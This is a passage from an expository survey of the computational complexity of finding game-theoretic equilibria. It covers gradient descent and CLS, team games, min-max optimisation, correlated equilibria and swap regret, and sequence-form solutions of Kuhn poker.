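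### Gradient descent and CLS

Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game might be easier if mixed equilibria also count as solutions. This problem is in PLS, because any pure equilibrium solves it, and in PPAD, like other problems of finding a Nash equilibrium. Researchers believe that neither class contains the other, so a problem in both is unlikely to be complete for either.

In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class *CLS*, for "continuous local search", to describe such problems. Its best-known member is based on gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. Gradient descent minimises a function f by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which f falls fastest. The problem is to find a point in a bounded region where the next step would be shorter than ε. This point need not be even a local minimum.

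Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that CLS was smaller than the intersection of PPAD and PLS. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proved that the two are equal, and that finding a stopping point of gradient descent is complete for the class even for functions of two variables. The proof turns an instance of End-of-Line into a function on a square. Descent can also stop at points that don't solve this instance, so the construction places an instance of a PLS-complete problem at each of them. Every stopping point therefore solves one of the two problems. If CLS had a polynomial-time algorithm, anyone given a PPAD-complete problem and a PLS-complete problem could solve at least one of them in polynomial time, but couldn't necessarily choose which.

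Gradient descent can still be fast in ordinary use, despite the theorem. If f lies between 0 and 1 and its slope does not change too abruptly, each step longer than ε lowers f by at least an amount proportional to ε². The number of steps before descent stops is therefore at most proportional to 1/ε², however many variables there are. The problem is hard only when ε is exponentially small.

*Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is also CLS-complete. The proof had to prevent the players from mixing over distant points, because the average of such points may be unrelated to where descent stops. In the basic version of the game, one group of players chooses a point x, another group chooses a point y, and all players receive a small multiple of the potential at x, minus the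 squared distance between x and y. Each group wants to be close to the other's average choice, which keeps their mixtures concentrated.

Their construction needed payoffs that depend on five players at once. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proved the same result for two much simpler kinds of game. In the first, players choose routes through a road network where each road's delay is proportional to its traffic. In the second, a polymatrix game, every player has two actions and each pair of neighbours receives equal payoffs from their interaction.

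### Teams

In a *team zero-sum game*, all members of a team receive the same payoff, and the members of the opposing team receive its negative. Each player randomises independently. If each team has one member, this is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. If one team has no opponents, the game is a potential game whose potential is the shared payoff. Equilibria are fairly easy to find in both cases, at least approximately, but combining the two cases makes the problem much harder.

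Suppose two teammates want to meet at one of two places, and an opponent watches one of the places. The team earns 1 if the teammates meet unobserved and 0 otherwise. If each teammate tosses a coin, they meet half the time, and the opponent is watching the other place in half of those meetings, so the team earns 1/4 on average. The team cannot guarantee more than this by randomizing independently. If the teammates choose the first place with probabilities p and q, they can guarantee only the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these two numbers is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4.

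But if the opponent had to commit to a strategy first, the teammates could both go to the place that was less likely to be watched and earn at least 1/2. The order of commitment matters, so the minimax theorem fails. The equilibria also have different values. In one, both teammates go to the first place, the opponent watches it, and the team earns nothing, yet no player can do better by switching alone.

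A team's *team-maxmin* value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that no equilibrium gives a team facing a single adversary more than this value, but that finding an equilibrium that achieves it is NP-hard. This is the same problem as finding the minmax value in Miltersen's proof, where two players try to keep a third player's payoff as low as possible.

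Finding any equilibrium is easier, and the difficulty depends on the size of the teams.

| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Error at which it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | None |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Inversely polynomial |

A single adversary's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so its best response is easy to calculate. The team can treat its payoff against that best response as a single function and improve it, much as gradient descent does. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, even for games that move through a series of states. No polynomial-time algorithm can achieve much higher precision unless all CLS problems can be solved in polynomial time. *The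 Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, proves this even for two-player teams. The proof uses the adversary to force the teammates to play the same strategy.

When both teams have at least two members, neither team's joint strategy is easy to optimise. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two teams of two. This makes the problem as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, even though there are only two opposing interests. The result also covers polymatrix games, for which earlier work had proved hardness only with three groups of players. It does not settle how hard it is to find an equilibrium with a fixed error.

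Teams do much better if their members can correlate their strategies. In the meeting game, the teammates could toss one coin beforehand and use the result to choose where they both go. They would always meet, and would earn 1/2 whichever place the opponent watched. A team that can do this acts as a single player whose actions are the combinations of its members' actions. If the game is written as a payoff table, a linear program can solve it in polynomial time.

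A shared coin helps less in games such as bridge, where partners can agree on a plan in advance but cannot see each other's cards. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) proves that calculating what a team can guarantee in a game tree against a single opponent who forgets nothing is NP-complete, with or without a shared coin. The problem is even harder between two teams, though a shared coin makes it somewhat easier.

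### Training networks against each other

Several machine-learning methods have the same structure as a contest between teams. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In adversarial training, a network learns to classify inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. In both, one side adjusts numbers x to minimise a function f(x, y), and the other adjusts numbers y to maximise it.

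The natural method is *gradient descent-ascent*, in which x takes a small step downhill and y takes a small step uphill. The players aim for a point where neither can improve by a small change, but even in simple cases the method may move away from such a point. Suppose f(x, y) = xy, with x and y between −1 and 1. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). With a step size of η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so each step multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 + η² until the players reach the edge of the square. Other methods solve this game easily. For instance, the players can average their past choices, as in the zero-sum games discussed earlier.

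For general functions, however, an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves that finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-hard, even when the allowed error is inversely polynomial. Gradient descent can reach that precision quickly when the problem is only to minimise a function. An earlier hardness proof applied only when each side's choice restricted the other's options, which is not the case in GANs.

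Earlier proofs that equilibria are hard to find often made one player imitate another. This does not work in a min-max problem, because if one side gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead represent each bit of a circuit by the distance between the two sides' numbers. A bit that should be 1 can come out as 0, but only if the numbers meet at a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem hidden in the function. Any local solution therefore solves either the circuit problem or the hidden one. Anagnostides and colleagues adapted this argument to prove their result about two teams of two players.

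Later papers closed several possible ways out:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, considered algorithms that learn about f only by evaluating it and its slope at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of evaluations must grow exponentially with the number of variables. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.
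- The functions in these proofs were complicated, but Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for sums of products of at most two variables, with each variable in at most three terms.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is CLS-hard even if each side controls a single number. Here the error must be exponentially small.

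Training a program against a copy of itself does not avoid the difficulty. The 2025 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues covers symmetric problems, in which swapping the two sides' choices reverses the sign of f. A solution in which both sides make the same choice always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. If both sides start from the same point and follow the same rule, their choices remain identical, so they can converge only to a solution of this kind. So no such rule can always converge in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. A solution in which the sides make different choices may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

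Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every function, but it does not show that the functions that arise in GAN training are among the hard ones. The proof therefore does not fully support their claim that the theorem is a fundamental reason why GANs are difficult to train. A method can also fail on an easy problem, as the cycling in the example with f(x, y) = xy shows.

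Designers can recover a guarantee by making f concave in y, so that any local maximum over y is also global. Known algorithms then find a local solution in time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. Designers can also look for a different kind of solution to min-max problems. Kalavasis and colleagues mention recent proposals that are tractable because, like correlated equilibrium, they do not require each side to settle on a single independent choice.

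## Correlated equilibrium and learning

In a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players need not randomise independently. A mediator, which could be a person, a program or a traffic light, draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends an action to each player. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. For example, the two firms could let a fair coin decide whether both adopt standard A or both adopt B. Neither could gain by switching alone, and each would expect a payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

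### When players may deviate

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's recommendation carries no information about the other players' actions, because everyone randomises independently. In a correlated equilibrium, the recommendation can carry such information, and obeying it must still be best once the player has seen it. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* only requires that obeying be at least as good, in expectation, as committing to a single action before seeing the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

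In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with a probability p that makes the other indifferent, so 6p + 2(1 − p) = 7p. This gives p = 2/3 and an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. The drivers crash one time in nine.

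A mediator can prevent the crashes by choosing each of the other three outcomes with probability 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and swerving would earn 6. If a driver is told to swerve, the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying earns 4 on average and going straight would earn 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. The recommendations must be private, because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

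The mediator can do slightly better by telling both drivers to swerve with probability 1/2 and choosing each of the two pure equilibria with probability 1/4. Each driver's expected payoff is then 5.25. When a driver is told to swerve, the other swerves with probability 2/3, so obeying and going straight both have an expected payoff of 14/3. If the mediator told both to swerve any more often, a driver told to swerve would do better by going straight, so no symmetric correlated equilibrium gives the drivers a higher expected payoff.

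Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each player has only two actions. A driver who opts out and always goes straight changes only what happens after the recommendation "swerve", and that deviation is already covered by the definition of correlated equilibrium. With three actions the concepts can differ. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) gives a game in which two players can each lead, follow or quit. If either quits, both earn 2. If one leads and the other follows, the leader earns 5 and the follower 1. If both lead or both follow, they earn nothing. Suppose a coin decides who is told to lead and who is told to follow. Each player then earns 3 on average, but would earn only 2.5 by always leading, 2 by always quitting or 0.5 by always following. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium,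 but not a correlated one, because a player told to follow earns 1 and could earn 2 by quitting.

### The linear program

For a game written as a payoff table, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium. Let μ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to Row and b to Column, and let u be Row's payoff. Row has no reason to replace a with a′ if

sum over b of μ(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

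There is one such constraint for each pair of Row's actions and one for each pair of Column's. The only other constraints are that the probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. In Chicken, Row's two incentive constraints are

- 2μ(Swerve, Straight) ≥ μ(Swerve, Swerve)
- μ(Straight, Swerve) ≥ 2μ(Straight, Straight)

and Column's are their mirror images. Maximising the drivers' total payoff gives 10.5, or 5.25 each.

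The constraints are linear because each probability μ(a, b) is a separate variable. In a Nash equilibrium, μ(a, b) would have to equal x(a)·y(b), the product of two unknown probabilities, and the constraints would no longer be linear. Because the constraints for correlated equilibria are linear, the solutions form a convex set, so any weighted average of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The program can also maximise any weighted sum of the players' payoffs. It can therefore find a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

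Correlated equilibria are not always simpler to write down than Nash equilibria. The sampling theorem from the section on approximate equilibrium gives each of two players a strategy that uses about log n/ε² actions, so together they use about (log n)²/ε⁴ combinations. These strategies also form an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves that some games, including some zero-sum games, need this many combinations, up to a constant factor. An ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium never needs more than about log n/ε² combinations.

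### Games with many players

The linear program has a variable for every cell of the payoff table. With fifty players and two actions each, it has more than 10¹⁵ variables, but only 100 incentive constraints. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden exploited this imbalance in succinct games.

Their method works on the dual program, which has few variables and a huge number of constraints. A solution to the dual would assign a nonnegative weight to each switch a player could make, such as Row's switch from Swerve to Straight. At every combination of actions, the weighted sum of the players' gains from switching would have to be positive. Such weights would prove that the game has no correlated equilibrium. Every game has one, so no such weights exist, but the failed search for them produces an equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden called the method "ellipsoid against hope", after the ellipsoid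 algorithm for linear programming.

Suppose the algorithm tries a weight of 1 on Row's switch from Swerve to Straight and 2 on the reverse switch. If Row swerves with probability 2/3, its weighted gain from one switch equals its weighted loss from the other, whatever the payoffs, because 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. Each player has such a balancing strategy for any set of weights, and a simple calculation finds it. If all the players use theirs independently, the weighted sum of gains averages zero, so it cannot be positive at every combination of actions.

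The algorithm uses this fact to rule out part of the space of possible weights, then tries new weights in the part that remains. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which present the method for coarse correlated equilibrium, the remaining space eventually becomes too small to contain a solution, and some mixture of the strategy profiles found along the way must then be an equilibrium. A small linear program can find the right mixture. The original method could miss an exact equilibrium, but *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, by Jiang and Leyton-Brown, gives a variant that always finds one in polynomial time.

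The method requires an algorithm that quickly calculates expected payoffs when players randomise independently, and a manageable number of actions for each player. Graphical games and polymatrix games meet both requirements.

The method does not control which equilibrium it finds, and finding the best one, meaning the one with the highest total payoff, can be NP-hard. In one example, each player in a network chooses red or blue and earns 1 for every neighbour with the other colour. One equilibrium is easy to find, because if everyone tosses a fair coin, no one can gain by switching. The colouring with the highest total payoff is also an equilibrium, because a player who gained by switching would raise the neighbours' total payoff by the same amount, pushing the overall total above its maximum. Finding the best correlated equilibrium therefore gives the largest possible number of connections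 between red and blue players. Computing that number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

### Learning without a mediator

Players can also reach correlated equilibria through repeated play, without a mediator. Suppose every player keeps its average external regret below ε, for instance by using multiplicative weights. If we pick a past round at random and draw actions from the strategies the players used in that round, no player could gain more than ε by always playing one fixed action instead. The resulting distribution over actions is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

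The distribution has to preserve which strategies the players used in the same round. In the leading game, players who take turns leading earn 3 each on average. If each tossed its own coin to decide whether to lead or follow, they would clash half the time and earn 1.5 each on average, and quitting would be better. Averaging each player's strategy separately works in two-player zero-sum games, but not in general.

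To reach a correlated equilibrium, players need a stricter measure called *swap regret*, which is the most a player could have gained with a rule that replaces each of its actions with another, such as "quit whenever I followed". The players who take turns to lead have no external regret, because any fixed action would have earned less than 3. But they followed in half the rounds and earned 1 when quitting would have earned 2, so their average swap regret is 0.5. If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the history of play is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium.

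Low swap regret also protects a player from manipulation. A strategic opponent can exploit some common algorithms that guarantee only low external regret. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in 2019 that an opponent facing a player with low swap regret cannot earn noticeably more in the long run than it would from the best Stackelberg commitment.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any algorithm for low external regret into one for low swap regret. A player with n actions follows these steps:

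1. Run n copies of the algorithm, one for each action. In each round, copy i proposes a mixed strategy qᵢ.
2. Find a mixed strategy p that stays the same if the player draws an action i from p and then replaces it with an action drawn from qᵢ.
3. Play p.
4. After the round, report each action's payoff to copy i, multiplied by p(i).

In Chicken, suppose the copy for Swerve assigns probability 3/4 to swerving and the copy for Straight assigns it 1/2. The driver should then swerve with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

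Copy i covers the share of play that p gives to action i. It has low external regret, so no single replacement for i would have done much better on that share than the copy's own proposals. By step 2, the proposals together earn exactly what p earns. So no rule for replacing actions would have earned much more than the player did.

The method needs about n log n/ε² rounds to reduce average swap regret to ε, compared with log n/ε² for external regret. With n = 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the multiplicative weights bound is about 1,400 rounds for external regret, and multiplying by n gives about 1.4 million for swap regret. A player who must commit to a single action in each round needs nearly n/ε² rounds against an adversary that adapts. Blum and Mansour asked whether a player who commits only to a mixed strategy, and learns every action's payoff afterwards, could need fewer.

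### Faster learning and its limits

In 2023, two teams independently found a method that is much faster when ε is fixed. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) presents one version, TreeSwap. It takes any algorithm with average external regret ε after M rounds and runs copies of it at d different speeds for Mᵈ rounds in total.

The slowest copy divides the rounds into M equal blocks. It keeps one strategy throughout each block, then updates it using the block's average payoffs. At the next level, a new copy starts in each block, divides it into M smaller blocks, and does the same. At the fastest level, strategies change every round. In each round, the player puts probability 1/d on the current strategy of each of the d levels.

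To bound the swap regret, let Sᵢ be the average payoff from choosing the best fixed action separately for each block in which a copy at level i runs. Each copy's external regret is at most ε, so level i earns at least Sᵢ − ε. A copy keeps its strategy fixed in each smaller block, so replacing its actions could raise the level's payoff to at most Sᵢ₊₁. The swap regret at level i is therefore at most Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ + ε. When we add up the levels, all the S terms cancel except the first and last, which differ by at most 1. Averaging over the d levels gives a swap regret of at most ε + 1/d.

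TreeSwap built on multiplicative weights achieves a swap regret of ε in (log n/ε²)^(O(1/ε)) rounds. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a similar bound of (log n/ε)^(O(1/ε)). For a fixed ε, both bounds grow as a power of log n rather than faster than n.

The number of rounds TreeSwap needs grows exponentially with 1/ε. For 1,000 actions and a swap regret of 0.2, these bounds give about 10³¹ rounds for TreeSwap with ten levels and about 350,000 for Blum and Mansour's method. TreeSwap is better only when the number of actions is extremely large.

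Lower bounds show that this many rounds are largely unavoidable. Peng and Rubinstein prove that, for some sequences of payoffs that do not depend on what the player does, any algorithm needs a number of rounds that is either exponential in 1/ε or close to n/ε². Dagan and colleagues prove weaker bounds, exponential in ε^(−1/6) for sequences of this kind and in ε^(−1/3) for an adversary that adapts to the player. In their proof of the ε^(−1/6) bound, the adversary arranges the actions in a binary tree and moves through its leaves from left to right. In each round it rewards one action on the path from the root to the current leaf, choosing those near the leaf more often. A player who uses an action on the path therefore regrets not using the one below it. To stop later rounds from cancelling this regret, the adversary sometimes replaces an action with a duplicate halfway through.

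The new algorithms also reduce the information that players need. For a fixed ε, they find an approximate correlated equilibrium of a two-player game after looking up roughly n payoffs, ignoring logarithmic factors, in a table of n² cells.

### Plans in game trees

The number of actions becomes astronomical in games with several moves. A strategy in a game tree is a complete plan that specifies an action for every *information set*, a set of positions that the player cannot tell apart. A player with thirty two-way decisions has more than a billion plans, so the linear program and ellipsoid against hope are both impractical. The timing of the mediator's advice also matters:

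- In a *normal-form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator gives each player a complete plan before the game starts.
- In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, introduced this concept.

Anagnostides and colleagues illustrate the difference in their paper on Markov games, which move through a series of states that all players can see. Suppose that before the standards game, Row can either take 5/4 and stop or continue. If Row continues, the mediator recommends a standard, chosen by coin toss, to both players. Row expects 1.5 from continuing, so it continues if it learns the result only after deciding. If the mediator reveals the whole plan first, Row stops whenever the recommended standard is B, because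 continuing would earn only 1. The coin toss is therefore part of an extensive-form correlated equilibrium but not of a normal-form one.

Learning more in advance gives players more opportunities to deviate profitably, so every normal-form correlated equilibrium corresponds to an extensive-form one, but not the other way round. The following table shows how hard the main concepts are to compute in game trees where players never forget what they knew or did. The last column covers finding an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given threshold.

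| Concept | Finding any equilibrium | Finding one above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-complete for two players, FIXP-complete in general | NP-complete for two players, ∃ℝ-complete in general |
| Normal-form correlated | In PPAD | EXPTIME-complete |
| Extensive-form correlated | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Normal-form coarse correlated | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel adapted the ellipsoid against hope algorithm in 2008 to find an extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Farina and Pipis (2024) generalized this approach in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*. Finding an extensive-form correlated equilibrium with a high total payoff also takes polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves, but is NP-complete in general.

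The threshold problem is much harder for normal-form correlated equilibria. Cheval and colleagues proved it PSPACE-hard for games with many players and chance moves. In 2026, Florian Horn proved the stronger result that it is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P equals NP. Writing out the full payoff table and solving the linear program takes exponential time, which matches this lower bound.

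This problem is probably harder than the corresponding one for Nash equilibria, which reverses the usual order. The Nash problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player can describe its strategy with separate probabilities at each information set. The best normal-form correlated equilibrium may instead have to mix exponentially many combinations of plans, as in the games that Cheval and colleagues constructed.

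### Finding any normal-form correlated equilibrium

The problem is more tractable when any normal-form correlated equilibrium is acceptable. The 2023 learning algorithms find an ε-approximate one in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but they do not extend to high precision. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove that reducing swap regret to an inverse-polynomial level takes exponentially many rounds in some game trees, even for players with unlimited computing power.

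Other kinds of algorithm may still succeed. In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium belongs to PPAD for any number of players. They used GPT-6.2 Astra to derive the results. Their method has three stages:

1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium with an extremely small error, which is a problem in PPAD. It is also an approximate correlated equilibrium, but it may involve exponentially many combinations of plans.
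2. Replace it with a mixture of far fewer combinations that leaves every player's gain from every possible deviation unchanged. If the tree has N endpoints, at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations are enough.
3. Use a linear program to adjust the probabilities of these combinations until no deviation is profitable.

The last stage always works if the original error is small enough. For any short list of combinations, the lowest achievable error is either zero or above a tiny threshold, so an error below the threshold can be eliminated. The final probabilities are rational, whereas a Nash equilibrium with three or more players may require irrational ones.

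Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players under certain limits on the number of combinations, which grow with the square of the tree's size. Their proof uses a public coin toss to decide whether the players play an ordinary two-player game or a matching game. In the matching game, each picks one of m labels. Row wins if the labels match, and Column wins if they differ. Neither player's plan may reveal anything about the other's label, so the mediator needs at least m² combinations. If the limit is only slightly higher than m², the mediator has too few extra combinations to correlate the players' actions much in the ordinary game, so its recommendations there form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

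A related result covers games in which players choose points in a continuous region. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies a game where one player chooses x to be close to the other's choice, y, and the other chooses y to be close to f(x). At a Nash equilibrium, x is a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator can recommend several values of x, each of which must be an average of f's values at the recommended points. A long list of such points is easy to find by applying f about 1/ε times, but finding a list that is short compared with 1/ε is PPAD-hard. In his 2009 survey, Roughgarden suggested that correlated equilibrium can be a better basis for predictions than Nash equilibrium, partly because it is easier to compute. These results make that argument less convincing for games with very large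 strategy spaces.

Some games with several moves are easier. For Markov games with a fixed number of players and a limited number of rounds, Anagnostides and colleagues find an ε-approximate normal-form correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. Working backwards from the end of the game, they choose a correlated equilibrium in each state that gives a player almost the same expected payoff whichever action the mediator recommends. Players who see the whole plan in advance then learn almost nothing about their future payoffs. In the coin-toss example, always recommending A would work, because Row would earn 2 for certain by continuing. The method requires every player to see the current state, which players can't do in games such as poker.

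Another approach is to consider fewer deviations. In a *linear correlated equilibrium*, no player can gain from a deviation that is a linear function of the recommended plan. This is still stricter than an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, but players can compute and learn it in polynomial time.

Finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree is known to be PPAD-hard only when the number of combinations the mediator can use is limited. It is unknown whether the problem is still PPAD-hard with a higher limit or no limit, so a polynomial-time algorithm may exist. It is also unknown, even for two players, whether an algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε. Such an algorithm could not rely on the players minimising swap regret independently, because that can take exponentially many rounds.

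## Games with moves over time and hidden information

Most real games last for several moves, and players often know things their opponents do not. A payoff table would need a row for every complete plan, so algorithms for such games usually work on the game tree instead. For two-player zero-sum games, they find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree if neither player forgets anything.

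### Game trees and Kuhn poker

A game in *extensive form* is a tree. At each branching point, either a player chooses a move or chance picks one with known probabilities, and each endpoint gives every player a payoff. An *information set* is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must use the same move, or the same probabilities over moves, at all of them.

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is a standard small example. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each pay 1 into the pot and receive one card. Player 1 can check or bet 1 more. After a bet, Player 2 must fold or pay 1 to call. After a check, Player 2 can check or bet 1, and if Player 2 bets, Player 1 must fold or call. A player who folds loses the pot, and otherwise the higher card wins. The winner gains 1, or 2 after a called bet.

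Each of the six possible deals leads to four decision points and five endpoints. Players see only their own card, so a player with the queen, for example, cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. The 24 decision points therefore form 12 information sets of two positions each, six for each player.

If the cards were face up, *backward induction* would solve the game. It starts with the last decisions, replaces each one with the payoff of its best move, and works back to the beginning. A player with the lower card folds when facing a bet, and a player with the higher card calls. Neither player can then gain by betting with the lower card, and the player with the higher card always wins exactly 1. The game has a value of 0, and the method evaluates each position only once.

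With hidden cards, backward induction fails at the first step. Suppose Player 2 has the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. So calling is better if Player 1 has the jack more than a quarter of the time when betting, and that frequency depends on how Player 1 would play each card.

Player 1's best play depends in turn on Player 2's. With the jack, Player 1 can check and fold, losing 1. A bluff wins 1 if Player 2 folds and loses 2 if Player 2 calls. Player 2 always calls with the king, so bluffing is better on average only if Player 2 calls with the queen less than a third of the time. Because each player's decision depends on the other's, an algorithm has to solve for them together.

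### The sequence form

A complete plan for Kuhn poker specifies one of two moves at each of a player's six information sets, so each player has 2⁶ = 64 plans. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a 64 × 64 payoff table and a game value of −1/18 to Player 1. Linear programming can easily solve a table of this size, but a player's number of plans doubles with each additional two-way decision.

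Using a separate probability for each decision would avoid this growth, but the payoffs would no longer be linear. For example, the probability that Player 1 checks with the queen and later calls is the product of two of Player 1's probabilities. The *sequence form* restores linearity by treating each such product as a single variable. Romanovskii published an equivalent method in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. In *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (1996), Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel used the sequence form to compute equilibria of two-player games in general.

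A *sequence* is a list of one player's moves on the way to a position. The method requires *perfect recall*, which means players never forget what they knew or did. All the positions in an information set then follow the same sequence of that player's moves. Each sequence is either empty or ends with a particular move at a particular information set, so a player has no more sequences than the tree has nodes. In Kuhn poker, each player has 13 sequences, the empty one and two for each information set. If the thirty two-way decisions in the last section's example each followed a different card, the player would have only 61 sequences.

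A player's strategy gives each sequence a weight, the probability that the player makes every move in the sequence when given the chance. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set, the weights of the sequences ending in the available moves must add up to the weight of the sequence leading there. If Player 1 always checks with the queen and then calls a third of the time, "check" has weight 1, "check, call" has 1/3 and "check, fold" has 2/3. Dividing a sequence's weight by the weight of the same sequence without its last move gives the probability of that move.

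The expected payoff is a sum over the endpoints. Each endpoint contributes its payoff, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves and one weight for each player. If one player's weights are fixed, this is linear in the other's, so a linear program can find a maximin strategy. For Kuhn poker, it has a variable for each of Player 1's weights and another for each of Player 2's information sets. Take the information set where Player 2 has the queen and faces a bet. Let j and k be Player 1's weights for betting with the jack and the king, and let w be this information set's contribution to Player 1's payoff. Since each deal has probability 1/6, the constraints are

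- w ≤ (j + k)/6, in case Player 2 folds;
- w ≤ (2k − 2j)/6, in case Player 2 calls.

Player 2 always moves exactly once, so Player 1 maximises the sum of the six contributions. In trees where Player 2 might move again, the constraints also include contributions from later information sets. The two limits above are equal when k = 3j. A quarter of the bets are then made with the jack, and at that proportion Player 2 is indifferent between folding and calling.

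In one equilibrium, Player 1 checks with every card. If Player 2 then bets, Player 1 folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen a third of the time. With the king, Player 2 always bets after a check and calls a bet. With the queen, Player 2 checks after a check, and calls a bet a third of the time. With the jack, Player 2 folds to a bet, and bluffs after a check a third of the time.

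| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | 4/3 |
| King | Queen | 1 |

The average is −1/18. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) reports experiments in which only the sequence form could handle larger games. The sequence form still gives a compact set of conditions when a two-player game is not zero-sum. A path-following method related to Lemke–Howson can then find an equilibrium, though no one has a polynomial bound on its steps.

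### When players forget

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard in games without perfect recall. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites this result in a survey of what makes games hard to solve.

Even a one-player game can be hard to solve. Suppose chance picks a condition from a SAT puzzle, and the player chooses one of its options, such as "x is false". The player then forgets everything except which variable the option was about, and must name a truth value for that variable. The player wins if the value agrees with the chosen option. Because the player cannot remember which condition came up, the answer for x has to be the same every time. The player can therefore guarantee a win exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and the game tree is hardly larger than the puzzle. The bridge partners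 mentioned earlier are in a similar position when they act as one team.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

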